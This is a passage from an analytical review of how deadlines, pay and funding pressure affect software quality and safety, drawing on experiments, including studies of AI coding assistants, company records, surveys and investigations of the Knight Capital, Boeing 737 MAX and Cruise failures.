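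Some freelancers also lacked the knowledge to store passwords securely. Eight of the 21 whom the client had asked for security did not provide it. Across both groups, eight freelancers ended up using Base64, a way of rewriting data that anyone can undo, and one of them thought the result "very tough to decrypt". Others used MD5, an outdated hash function that the study still counted as secure. By a stricter standard, only five of the 21 asked for security scored six out of seven points, the highest score anyone achieved. A client who asks for security but cannot check the work may therefore get something that only looks secure. The researchers deliberately played such a client, accepting any password that looked scrambled.

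Holmstrom and Milgrom's model partly fits these results. In the model, a fixed fee affects whether someone takes a job, but not how they divide their effort once they have it. When the job description mentioned security, 14 of 20 freelancers accepted the job at €200, and only 11 of 31 at €100. Among those who did the work, doubling the fee made no clear difference to security, but asking for security did. However, the model assumes that engineers know how to do the neglected task, and many of these freelancers did not. Their mistakes are closer to the failures of knowledge that Gogoll describes.

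The high refusal rate also weakens the comparison. Freelancers who knew how much work secure storage takes may have turned down the €100 job, leaving the client with those who knew less. The freelancers all came from one website and worked alone on a short contract, without the prospect of promotion, whereas salaried engineers may have colleagues who review their code or a company standard to follow. The study measures how often developers put outsiders at risk but not how often those outsiders were harmed, since nobody broke into the site.

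Developers' own accounts of their security practices may be unreliable. Of 30 freelancers who said they store passwords securely without being told to, 14 had first submitted an insecure solution.

### Faster work when somebody checks it

The students in Austin's game and the freelancers could hide shortcuts from the manager or client they worked for. *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) studied time pressure where bad work was much harder to hide. The researchers asked 54 students at Aalto University in Finland to list the defects in the requirements for a cash machine or an online shop and write test cases. Most students did this twice, once with time pressure and once without, which produced 97 observations.

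The researchers created time pressure by multiplying each student's marks by a factor that fell with every minute, from 1.8 for finishing in 5 minutes to 1 at 45 minutes and 0.2 at 85. The stakes were small, since the marks counted for at most 3.6 per cent of the course.

| | With time pressure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Score for test cases | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
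| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

Students under pressure found about 37 per cent more defects per hour and scored 43 per cent more per hour on the test cases. The drop in total defects found was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could have missed a moderate loss. Students who spent longer on the task did find more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues also gave every defect equal weight, so a trivial ambiguity counted as much as a fault that could empty a customer's account.

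Students worked faster without an obvious loss of quality, but this is compatible with Austin's model because the researchers counted the defects and scored the tests. A student who rushed and found no defects would have gained nothing by it. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect a bonus for speed to do less damage when the employer can also measure quality. Most firms don't know how many defects a reviewer missed until the software fails.

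Safety depends more on the total number of defects found than on the number found per hour. A firm could use the hours it saves to have a second person check the requirements, which might make the software safer, or to release the product earlier. The experiment can't be used to predict which it would do, because the people who control the budget decide that.

Mäntylä and colleagues recommended moderate pressure for limited periods, on simple and well-structured tasks. They warned against it for work such as programming an encryption algorithm, where one correct answer matters more than many adequate ones. Industry experience may also matter. Students who had it found slightly more defects under pressure (4.8 against 4.2), while those without it found fewer (4.1 against 5.1), but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. A single session also cannot show the effects of months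 of pressure. Each student worked alone, with no colleague to impress and no software to maintain afterwards.

Other experiments found drawbacks to time pressure. *More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013), an earlier experiment with 130 participants, found that time pressure made manual testing 71 per cent more efficient, but testers found fewer defects in total. The groups had not worked under equal conditions, which was one reason for the 2014 study. Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2001) tested only ten people and found that programmers under pressure spent less effort and made more errors. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023) combined several experiments and reported that pressure made testers more prone to confirmation bias, which in testing means checking that a program works instead of trying to break it. A tester who does this can run many tests without trying the rare situations in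 which people get hurt.

There are few experiments on this subject. The systematic review *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) included 102 papers, of which 12 were experiments.

### Developers with AI assistants

AI coding assistants might change these results, since they save time and may supply security knowledge that a hurried freelancer lacks. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one engineer reported finishing in a week what used to take a month or more. The engineers in that study relied on their assistants but kept doubting whether the code was secure. Like slack in Austin's model, faster coding makes unrealistic deadlines rarer, unless managers shorten the deadlines to match. If they do, the pressure remains and engineers have more code to check.

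*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with developers from Upwork, another website for freelancers. The researchers paid each developer $60 to program user accounts and a personal list of web links. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The researchers then checked the code for five common weaknesses, including badly stored passwords. Security did not differ significantly between the groups in the final sample of 159 developers. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, and AI did not fully make up for a lack of it.

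The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 of the 189 developers who finished because they had used the wrong tools, including seven who used AI although the instructions forbade it. These exclusions weaken the random assignment. The paid version of Gemini dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

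Earlier experiments on AI coding assistants that Jost and colleagues review had mixed results. Perry and colleagues found that 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code with an early OpenAI model. Sandoval and colleagues found that an assistant made little difference to the security of code written by 58 students. Asare and colleagues found that using GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure code on a harder problem but not on an easier one.

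*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) tested 44 professional developers with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, particularly on complex tasks, but none produced a fully secure solution in either condition. The developers were told beforehand that security would be assessed, yet only a few considered it when they used Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. A reward for security would do little for developers who, like the freelancers who chose Base64, already believe that their code is safe.

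Neither of the 2026 experiments varied the deadline or the pay. Both also drew the developers' attention to security, so they cannot show whether an AI assistant compensates when a client doesn't mention it. A direct test would repeat the freelancer study with AI assistants and leave security out of the instructions for half of the developers.

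## Company records and surveys of software work

The students and freelancers in the experiments worked for hours or days, and none of them risked their careers. Company records cover months of work and far more money, but managers don't assign tight deadlines at random. A project under pressure may also have been harder or more important than the others, or its team may have asked for more time than it needed.

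### Budget pressure and schedule pressure

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, studied projects at an international technology firm with annual turnover of $25 billion. They measured pressure as the gap between the budget or schedule a team thought realistic and the one it got after negotiating with the client. A team that estimates 1,000 hours and gets 900 is under 10 per cent budget pressure. They compared how much work the projects took and how long they lasted, allowing for size, complexity, defects and the maturity of the firm's working methods.

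They expected moderate pressure to help and heavy pressure to hurt. The usual test for such a turning point is a regression with a squared term:

effort = b₀ + b₁P + b₂P² + other factors,

where P is the pressure. If b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, effort falls at first and then rises, with its lowest point at P = −b₁/(2b₂).

Budget pressure fitted this pattern. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, gives the thresholds for the study's 66 projects in its summary, *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?* Projects with budget cuts of up to about 10 per cent took less work and were delivered earlier. Cuts of 10 to 25 per cent brought no further gain. Beyond 25 per cent, projects became less productive, and productivity fell further as the cuts grew. Simula expects the thresholds to be higher for simple tasks and lower for very complicated ones, so managers elsewhere can't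 rely on the 10 per cent figure.

Nan and Harter found no significant turning point for schedule pressure. Simula reports no measurable effect at all, whereas *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* interprets the same regressions as showing that projects with tighter schedules finished sooner. Nan and Harter suspected that clients' involvement had reduced the benefits of a tighter schedule. Simula adds that managers limited the damage from very tight schedules by bringing in more people. This goes against Brooks's law, the rule of thumb that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

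None of this shows that software built on a smaller budget is equally good. Nan and Harter controlled for defects in order to compare productivity, and did not try to explain quality itself. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* cites figures from their paper's appendix, where the quality measure has a correlation of −0.51 with budget pressure and +0.51 with schedule pressure. The review takes the measure to be defects per unit of size, which would mean fewer defects under tight budgets and more under tight schedules. However, an earlier paper by Nan and Harter's group measured quality as lines of code per defect. If the 2009 figures use the same measure, they mean the opposite. They are also raw correlations, which don't account for differences in size and complexity between projects.

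In that earlier paper, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (2003), Nan, Harter and Thomas used records from 1984 to 1994 at a firm with a turnover of $1 billion a year. They did find a turning point for schedule pressure. Projects finished soonest when management cut the team's estimate by 55 per cent, and took the least work when it cut the estimate by 74 per cent, though the result for work appeared with only one of the two statistical methods they tried. They found no significant effect on quality, and concluded that managers could save time and money without making the software worse. That conclusion is too strong, because they also described their sample as small (without giving its size), and a small sample can easily miss a real increase in defects.

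A team's estimate may not be an honest forecast either. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* describes a field study by Jemielniak in which some engineers admitted that estimating had become guessing what managers and customers wanted to hear. This makes the measured pressure too low. A team that expects cuts might instead ask for too much, which makes the measured pressure too high. The firm that Nan and Harter studied tried to minimise such bias, so its records are better than most.

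Basten (2017), in *The Role of Time Pressure in Software Projects*, reviewed 13 studies and found inconsistent results, partly because researchers defined time pressure differently, so a result under one definition may not hold under another. Some defined it as a feeling that time was short, Nan and Harter as a gap between two schedules, and Austin as the chance that a deadline was unrealistic.

### Pressure and defects

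*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* also covers studies of company records that bear more directly on quality. In Cataldo's study of projects spread over several sites, time pressure, measured by how many tasks ran at once, was the most important source of errors. The expected number of defects was 47 per cent higher in the most pressed work than in the least pressed. Cataldo and Herbsleb examined 1,195 features in a project of 1.5 million lines of code and found that each additional week spent on a feature was associated with a 0.8 per cent lower likelihood that it would fail when combined with the rest of the software. However, Hale and colleagues found no significant difference in defects between projects with hurried and normal schedules.

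The reviewers counted nine papers, based on company records or experiments, that suggested lower quality under time pressure and three that suggested higher quality. In two of those three, the difference was so small that chance could easily explain it. The reviewers suspect that quality falls because people spend less time on the work. If so, hiring another tester might help as much as extending the deadline.

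At one telecommunications company, staff blamed time pressure for 40 per cent of defects. They blamed it for 70 per cent of faulty algorithms but only 17 per cent of missing or wrong functions. This is bad for safety because a client is likely to notice a missing button but not a calculation that goes wrong in rare conditions. The percentages depend on staff's judgements about causes, though, and it is more comfortable to blame the schedule than a colleague.

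Lavallée and Robillard found another problem at a telecommunications company, where a technical fault needed one proper company-wide solution but no team wanted to pay for it. Instead, at least 12 teams applied the same cheap patch, each to protect its own budget, and the company ended up with a worse system. As with an externality, each team left part of the cost to others, although here the cost stayed inside the firm.

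### An order to double output

AI coding assistants give managers a reason to raise output targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers whose management had ordered them to double their output. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that such a target would reduce effort on work that doesn't count towards it, such as carefully reading a colleague's code.

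Firms often judge the results by the merge rate, which is the share of proposed changes that reviewers accept into the product, and the revert rate, which is the share of accepted changes that somebody later removes. Both are easy to extract from a firm's records, but neither measures safety.

Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day to review ten changes, or half an hour for each. If the number of changes doubles, the reviewer has 15 minutes for each. If the reviewer still accepts nine out of ten, the merge rate stays the same even though each change gets half the scrutiny. A steady revert rate can mislead too. If developers revert 2 per cent of changes both before and after the order, but the number of changes doubles, reviewers have let through twice as many mistakes.

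People also revert a change only after they notice a problem. In the freelancer experiment, a registration page that stored readable passwords worked well for the client. A change like that could pass review, stay in the product for years, and appear in the firm's records as a success.

### Making security flaws public

Security researchers who find a flaw can tell the vendor privately or announce it publicly. An announcement gives the vendor a reason to hurry because customers and the press learn about the flaw, but it also alerts attackers. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues asked whether vendors patch faster after public disclosure. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors.

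*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier conference version, found that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely, or about 2.4 times as likely, to patch a still-unpatched flaw in a given week. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that keep their code secret. Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because the centre had better contacts with them or because its analysis helped them.

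These results are observational. Somebody chose which flaws to publish and when, and that choice may have depended on how dangerous a flaw was or how the vendor had behaved. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long public and private flaws went without a patch, using data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had made available. A plain comparison like this can mislead because it doesn't separate the effect of publicity from that of severity, which may influence both whether a flaw becomes public and how soon the vendor fixes it.

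If the result holds, vendors could have patched sooner but needed outside pressure to do it. An engineer who wants time to fix a flaw has a stronger case once customers are asking about it. It is less certain that outsiders end up safer, because a patch that arrives 29 days earlier protects people only after users install it, and until then attackers know where to look. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, mention that an industry body recommended a compromise in which the vendor gets 30 days to prepare a patch before anyone announces the flaw.

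### What a flaw costs the vendor's shareholders

Telang and Wattal asked whether investors punish vendors for security flaws. This was doubtful because software licences usually limit the vendor's liability, and because investors already know that all large programs have flaws, so one more might not surprise them.

The study used about 146 announcements concerning 18 publicly traded vendors, collected from newspapers and industry sources over more than five years. It was an event study, which estimates how a share price would have moved on a given day without the news and treats the difference from the actual movement as the effect of the news.

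On average, a vendor lost about 0.6 per cent of its market value, or $0.86 billion, on the day a flaw in its software was announced. These figures imply a typical market value of well over $100 billion, so the dollar figure describes software giants, not ordinary firms. The loss was about 0.8 percentage points larger when the vendor had no patch ready. It was also larger for severe flaws and for flaws that could expose confidential information. It was no larger when an outsider found the flaw than when the vendor did.

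Telang and Wattal describe the vendor's cost with a simple formula:

cost to vendor = cost of patch + λ × cost to users.

The factor λ is the share of the users' loss that the vendor bears through lost sales, a damaged reputation or, if the law changes, liability. If a flaw costs users $10 million and λ is 0.2, the vendor bears $2 million of that loss plus the cost of the patch.

The share-price results suggest that λ is above zero. Telang and Wattal cite an estimate that a security fix costs $2,000 to $9,000 during testing and more than four to eight times as much after release. Even after release, then, a fix costs tens of thousands of dollars, a tiny fraction of a fall in value of $0.86 billion. Unless investors overreacted, they must have feared something other than the repair bill, most likely lost customers or further flaws. We can't tell from a one-day fall whether that fear was justified.

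Yet the formula counts users' losses but not those of outsiders, who have no purchases to withhold. The results are therefore better evidence of the gap between the vendor and its customers than of that between the vendor and everyone else.

The sample also includes only flaws that somebody found and thought worth announcing. A vendor can avoid the 0.6 per cent loss by building more secure software or by keeping its flaws out of the news. The study did not measure what the vendor had gained by releasing early. If an earlier launch brings in more than the later fall in the share price takes away, the vendor still has a financial reason to release early. Competitors have their own reasons to look for flaws. Telang and Wattal mention a security company that published an alert about a rival's firewall on the day the rival usually held its American investor conference.

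### Innovation after a stock-market listing

A stock-market listing changes who funds a firm. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) studied what happens to research after a listing, using some 1,800 American firms that had applied to list between 1985 and 2003. Most went ahead, while a little over 300 withdrew and stayed private. Firms may choose to list when their best inventions are behind them, so comparing all listed firms with all private ones would not show the effect of listing.

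Firms also choose whether to withdraw, and a firm in trouble may be more likely to do so. To avoid this problem, Bernstein used changes in the NASDAQ stock index in the two months after each application. More firms withdraw when the index falls, but a fall is unlikely to depend on the quality of one applicant's research. Firms that applied before a fall therefore serve as a comparison group for firms that applied before a rise.

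After firms went public, the quality of their patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by roughly 40 per cent. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The firms also hired new inventors and bought more innovation from outside. Bernstein found a smaller decline where managers were better protected from shareholders, which suggests that market pressure was part of the cause.

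The departures may affect software quality, since people who leave take their knowledge of old shortcuts with them. A simpler explanation than conflict with the new funders could be that a listing lets employees sell their shares and afford to leave. The firms came from many industries, and patent citations don't measure defects or safety. A listed AI lab might lose safety researchers in the same way, but Bernstein's data cannot show whether it would release more dangerous products.

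### What practitioners say about deadlines and debt

Ramač, Mandić and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt*, combined surveys of 653 practitioners in six countries. The respondents named deadlines more often than any other cause of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make software harder to work on later. The effects they mentioned most often were late delivery, code that is hard to maintain, and rework. If they are right, teams that take shortcuts to meet one deadline make the next one harder to meet.

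About 22 per cent of the examples concerned software design and 20 per cent testing. Missing tests are more likely than design problems to endanger people, though a missing test in a spelling checker is unlikely to hurt anyone. The survey had no question about whether anyone came to harm. Almost a third of respondents had never heard of technical debt, so the answers on causes come mostly from people who already thought about their work in these terms.

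The wording of the question also affects the answer. In an earlier survey that Ramač and colleagues review, Ernst and colleagues asked 536 people in three large organisations to rank a list of 14 possible causes of technical debt. Poor early architectural choices emerged as a key source. Deadlines may still contribute, since a hurried team may make worse choices, but the result shows that engineers don't attribute all debt to managers.

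Ramač and colleagues also repeat an estimate that firms waste about 25 per cent of development effort on problems from technical debt. For one of the studies behind such estimates, *Technical Debt Cripples Software Developer Productivity* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2018), 43 developers repeatedly reported over several weeks how much time they had lost. They lost an average of 23 per cent of their time, which for a team of ten is equivalent to more than two full salaries.

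The figure comes from developers' own estimates and leaves out the time that the original shortcuts saved. A shortcut that saved a month and later added three weeks of work would count only as three weeks of waste. The studies are evidence that old flaws are a burden, but not that avoiding shortcuts would have freed a quarter of the budget.

### Different views of the same software

Clients and developers may disagree about whether software is finished. According to *Technical debt and agile software development practices and processes* (Holvitie, Licorish and colleagues, 2018), clients check whether the promised features work, while developers also see how they built them. A team might connect two components with a makeshift interface that works for now but needs replacing before the next feature. Only the developers know this, so they have to decide whether to spend time replacing it.

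This was the premise of Holvitie and colleagues' argument, not a finding of their survey of 184 practitioners in Brazil, Finland and New Zealand. Respondents thought that common practices such as coding standards and regularly tidying code reduced technical debt. Holvitie and colleagues still considered competing interests a concern. They cite interviews with four software architects, who said that people outside the technical team often decided to take on debt.

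In a model from Wiese's research with Borowa, the managers of IT departments are the link between developers and the business. They often understand technical debt and know where a deadline came from, but they don't feel the effects of bad code directly. Wiese gives the example of a developer who discovers that a two-day change will take two weeks because an old part of the code needs to be redesigned. The project manager can't make up the lost time, the product arrives late, and the annoyed customer considers leaving. If nobody explains the cause, the customer sees only a late delivery, and the natural response is to demand a firmer deadline next time.

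Rank also affects how serious a problem people think lack of time is. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* reviews a study by Baddoo and colleagues in which entry-level staff named lack of time as the biggest obstacle to better working methods. More senior managers gave it less weight. Either group could be wrong, since each lacks information that the other has.

Lohan, Acton and Conboy (2014) surveyed 119 developers for *An Investigation into Time Pressure, Group Cohesion and Decision Making*. Groups that saw time pressure as a challenge rated their decisions more highly, but groups that saw it as an obstacle did not rate theirs significantly lower. The ratings measured confidence and agreement within the group, and a team can agree confidently on a release that turns out to be unsafe.

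### Engineers with ethical concerns

Few surveys of technical debt ask about harm to outsiders. Widder and colleagues (2023) asked about it more directly in *It's about power*. They surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, on five continents and in organisations that included non-profits and firms outside the technology industry. Participants described their concerns in their own terms, and their answers ranged from simple bugs to military uses, surveillance and doubts about whether a whole industry should exist.

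Many participants had recognised a problem but felt unable to solve it. Their insecure circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not get the changes they wanted. Widder and colleagues concluded that training engineers to notice ethical problems is not enough, and that engineers also need more power, including collective power, to act on them.

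Gogoll's explanation, that warnings get lost between people who are all willing to listen, doesn't fit these cases well, because the participants mostly knew what troubled them.

People with strong ethical concerns were probably more likely to take part, so the study cannot measure how common such concerns are. It also does not establish that the participants were right. An engineer may object to a military contract that the public supports, or worry about a bug that would never have hurt anyone. The participants' managers might have described the same disputes differently.

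### Comparing records with surveys

Company records and surveys have almost opposite weaknesses. A firm's records can show that a project with a tight budget took longer or that a vendor patched a flaw late, but they seldom show why. If a vendor left a flaw alone for a month, the records would show the same patch date whether managers wanted new features, engineers didn't understand the flaw, or the fix broke something else.

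Survey researchers do ask for reasons, but they mostly ask engineers, who may prefer to blame deadlines, which other people usually set, than their own carelessness. Engineers' reports can also differ greatly from their behaviour, as with the freelancers who claimed to store passwords securely although many had first submitted an insecure solution. Few researchers have asked the same questions of the investors and clients who set the budgets, so the funders' reasons are largely missing.

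In surveys, engineers blame deadlines for poor work, and several sets of company records also link time pressure to more defects. But both kinds of evidence concern quality in general rather than safety. Most of these studies count a defect in a report's layout the same as one that could injure someone.

| Study | What it measured | What it can show about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nan and Harter | Work and time needed | Nothing directly |
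| He and colleagues | Developers' output under an order to double it | Little, since merge and revert rates can miss dangerous flaws |
| Arora and colleagues | Time until a security patch | How long people remain exposed, but not how many suffer harm |
| Telang and Wattal | Share price after news of a security flaw | Whether shareholders have a reason to want secure software |
| Bernstein | Patent citations and inventors' departures | Nothing directly |
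| Ramač and colleagues | Practitioners' views on technical debt | Mainly that tests are often missing |
| Widder and colleagues | Engineers' ethical concerns and what they did | Which harms engineers worry about, but not whether they occurred |

The studies of security flaws come closest to safety, because attackers can use a flaw to hurt people who had no say in how the vendor built the software. But Arora and colleagues measured how many days vendors took to release a patch, and Telang and Wattal measured changes in vendors' market value, so neither study shows how many people were harmed. To connect an engineer's motive with an injury, investigators have to reconstruct a single case from internal messages, test results and testimony. They usually do this only after a serious failure, so their evidence is more detailed but leaves out projects where similar pressure did no harm.

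## Investigated failures at Knight Capital, Boeing and Cruise

Investigators of three well-known failures gathered enough internal evidence to ask who knew of the weakness, who could have paid to fix it, who bore the loss and what changed afterwards. Knight Capital, a stockbroker, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 45 minutes. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco.

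### Knight Capital and the eighth server

In 2012, Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. On the morning of 1 August, SMARS sent out millions of orders while handling just 212 small ones. Within 45 minutes Knight had traded more than 397 million shares, and the unwanted holdings cost it over $460 million.

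The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the fault back nine years. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

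In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter was no longer there to stop it.

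The developers in Austin's plant knew that their shortcut would fail. At Knight, people had chosen to leave the old Power Peg code in place, but nobody realised that it was still on the eighth server. Wiese's example of harmless technical debt is a flaw in an old system that nobody will modify again. Power Peg must have looked like that in 2003. It became dangerous because Knight twice changed the code around it.

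Staff had a chance to find out in time. Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Once the trouble began, Knight's engineers tried removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this turned on Power Peg there too.

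Knight's managers could have paid for better controls, and the most obvious was a cheap second check of the installation. The SEC thought a written procedure requiring this check could have averted the accident. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for releasing code, but the SMARS team did not. A second check costing $1,000 in staff time would have been worthwhile even if it prevented only one such loss in 460,000 releases.

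Managers had also received a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

The owners had poor information, and nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that they had refused to pay for a second check. A new SEC rule required brokers to control the risks of automated trading, so in 2011 Knight's compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Neither they nor anyone above them examined what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Eight senior employees then signed statements to the chief executive, who signed a certificate for the whole firm in March 2012. All of them believed that Knight complied with the rule, and each level had relied on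 an assurance from the level below.

Knight's owners bore most of the loss. Other traders were affected too, because the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight was doing over half the trading in them. The SEC found that some traders got worse prices and others better ones, so gains to some outsiders offset part of the harm to others. The weak controls were against the owners' interest, so this was a failure inside the firm.

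The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the new rule. That can't have added much to the owners' motives. The SEC also addressed the lack of information by requiring Knight to pay an independent consultant to review how it developed and released software. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the agency's consent. By then Knight's parent company had merged with the trading firm GETCO. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

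### Boeing and the cost of pilot training

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

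The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, partly to prepare new legislation, so its harsher adjectives deserve some caution. The e-mails and minutes it quotes are stronger evidence, and they show that people inside Boeing had noticed each of the main weaknesses before airlines began flying the plane.

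| Date | What people at Boeing did or learned | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, but investigators found no sign that it told the regulator, airlines or pilots |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system | The minutes warned that calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact" |
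| December 2015 | An employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| March 2016 | Two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the plane's tail surface further at low speed | Hours later, the regulator let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, employees raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation | Colleagues dismissed the concerns |

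The regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds.

Boeing could have paid for a safer design, but it was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the 737 MAX's electronics and considered further cuts to flight-test support and simulator work. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing gave the program's chief engineer, Michael Teal, stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the company rewarded something easy to measure, and the options did not depend on how MCAS would behave with a broken sensor.

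Boeing had an even clearer financial motive to avoid additional pilot training. In 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required 737 pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. If being open about MCAS had raised the chance of a simulator requirement by only 10 percentage points, it would have cost Boeing an expected $20 million to $39 million on this contract alone.

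The training goal also affected the design. In 2013, an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes an estimate of airspeed that can be compared with the measured speed. Boeing's 787 already had one. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The evidence doesn't establish that the device would have prevented either crash.

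Boeing's financial motives explain why it said so little about MCAS better than they explain why the system relied on one sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed that reliance to faulty assumptions about how pilots would react. Engineers shared those assumptions, so the fault did not lie only with managers. When an employee worried in 2016 about false readings, the people who disagreed were mainly Boeing's own test pilots. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot could end up fighting the system.

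Information also failed to pass up to Teal, who approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He said he had relied on his engineers, but none of them formally reported to him. Gogoll's account of knowledge scattered across different people fits this case well but fits the 2013 plan badly, because the people at that meeting understood what they were leaving out and why.

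The FAA had delegated part of its inspection work to *authorized representatives*, Boeing employees who checked designs on its behalf. They had two principals: the FAA, which relied on their judgement, and Boeing, which paid them and made decisions about their careers. At least four of them knew about the slow simulator response, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

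Boeing surveyed these representatives in 2016, during the certification of the MAX. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. The survey measured perceptions, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but Boeing learned of the problem from it about two years before the first crash.

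The same conflict seems to have affected another safety feature, an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing reported to its supplier that the alert did not work on most MAX planes. Boeing planned to fix the software in 2020, and one authorized representative agreed to the delay. It prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and had delivered about 200 planes with the fault by the time of the first crash. Postponing the repair might have been defensible, since the FAA said the planes had not needed the alert to meet its safety rules, but it is much harder to defend leaving airlines and pilots to believe that the alert worked.

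Most of the harm fell on people outside the company. All 346 people on the two planes died, and a rescue diver died while searching for bodies. The passengers had paid an airline, but they had no part in Boeing's decisions and could not judge the software. Boeing's shareholders suffered too, with company losses in the billions of dollars according to Levin (2020), *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*. With hindsight, even an owner who cared only about money would have paid for a safer MCAS. But before the crashes, the cost of training was certain to anyone who read the Southwest contract, while the crashes were only a possibility.

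China, the European Union and Canada had already grounded the MAX when the FAA did so, three days after the second crash. The plane was still out of service 18 months later, as inspectors kept finding other problems. In January 2021, Boeing agreed with the US Justice Department to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for the airlines that had bought the planes, over three times the $500 million for the victims' families, who could also sue.

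### Cruise and the video that was supposed to speak for itself

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79 per cent of it, but mostly left it to run itself. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Fortune (2024) reported that the software had mistaken the accident for a side collision. Cruise designed its cars to clear the lane after a minor collision, which is sensible if nobody is under the car, and they could travel up to 100 feet to find a safe place.

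Cruise (2024) filed an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff. They did not examine how safe the cars were or how Cruise tested them, so their findings cannot show whether engineers knew about this weakness before the accident.

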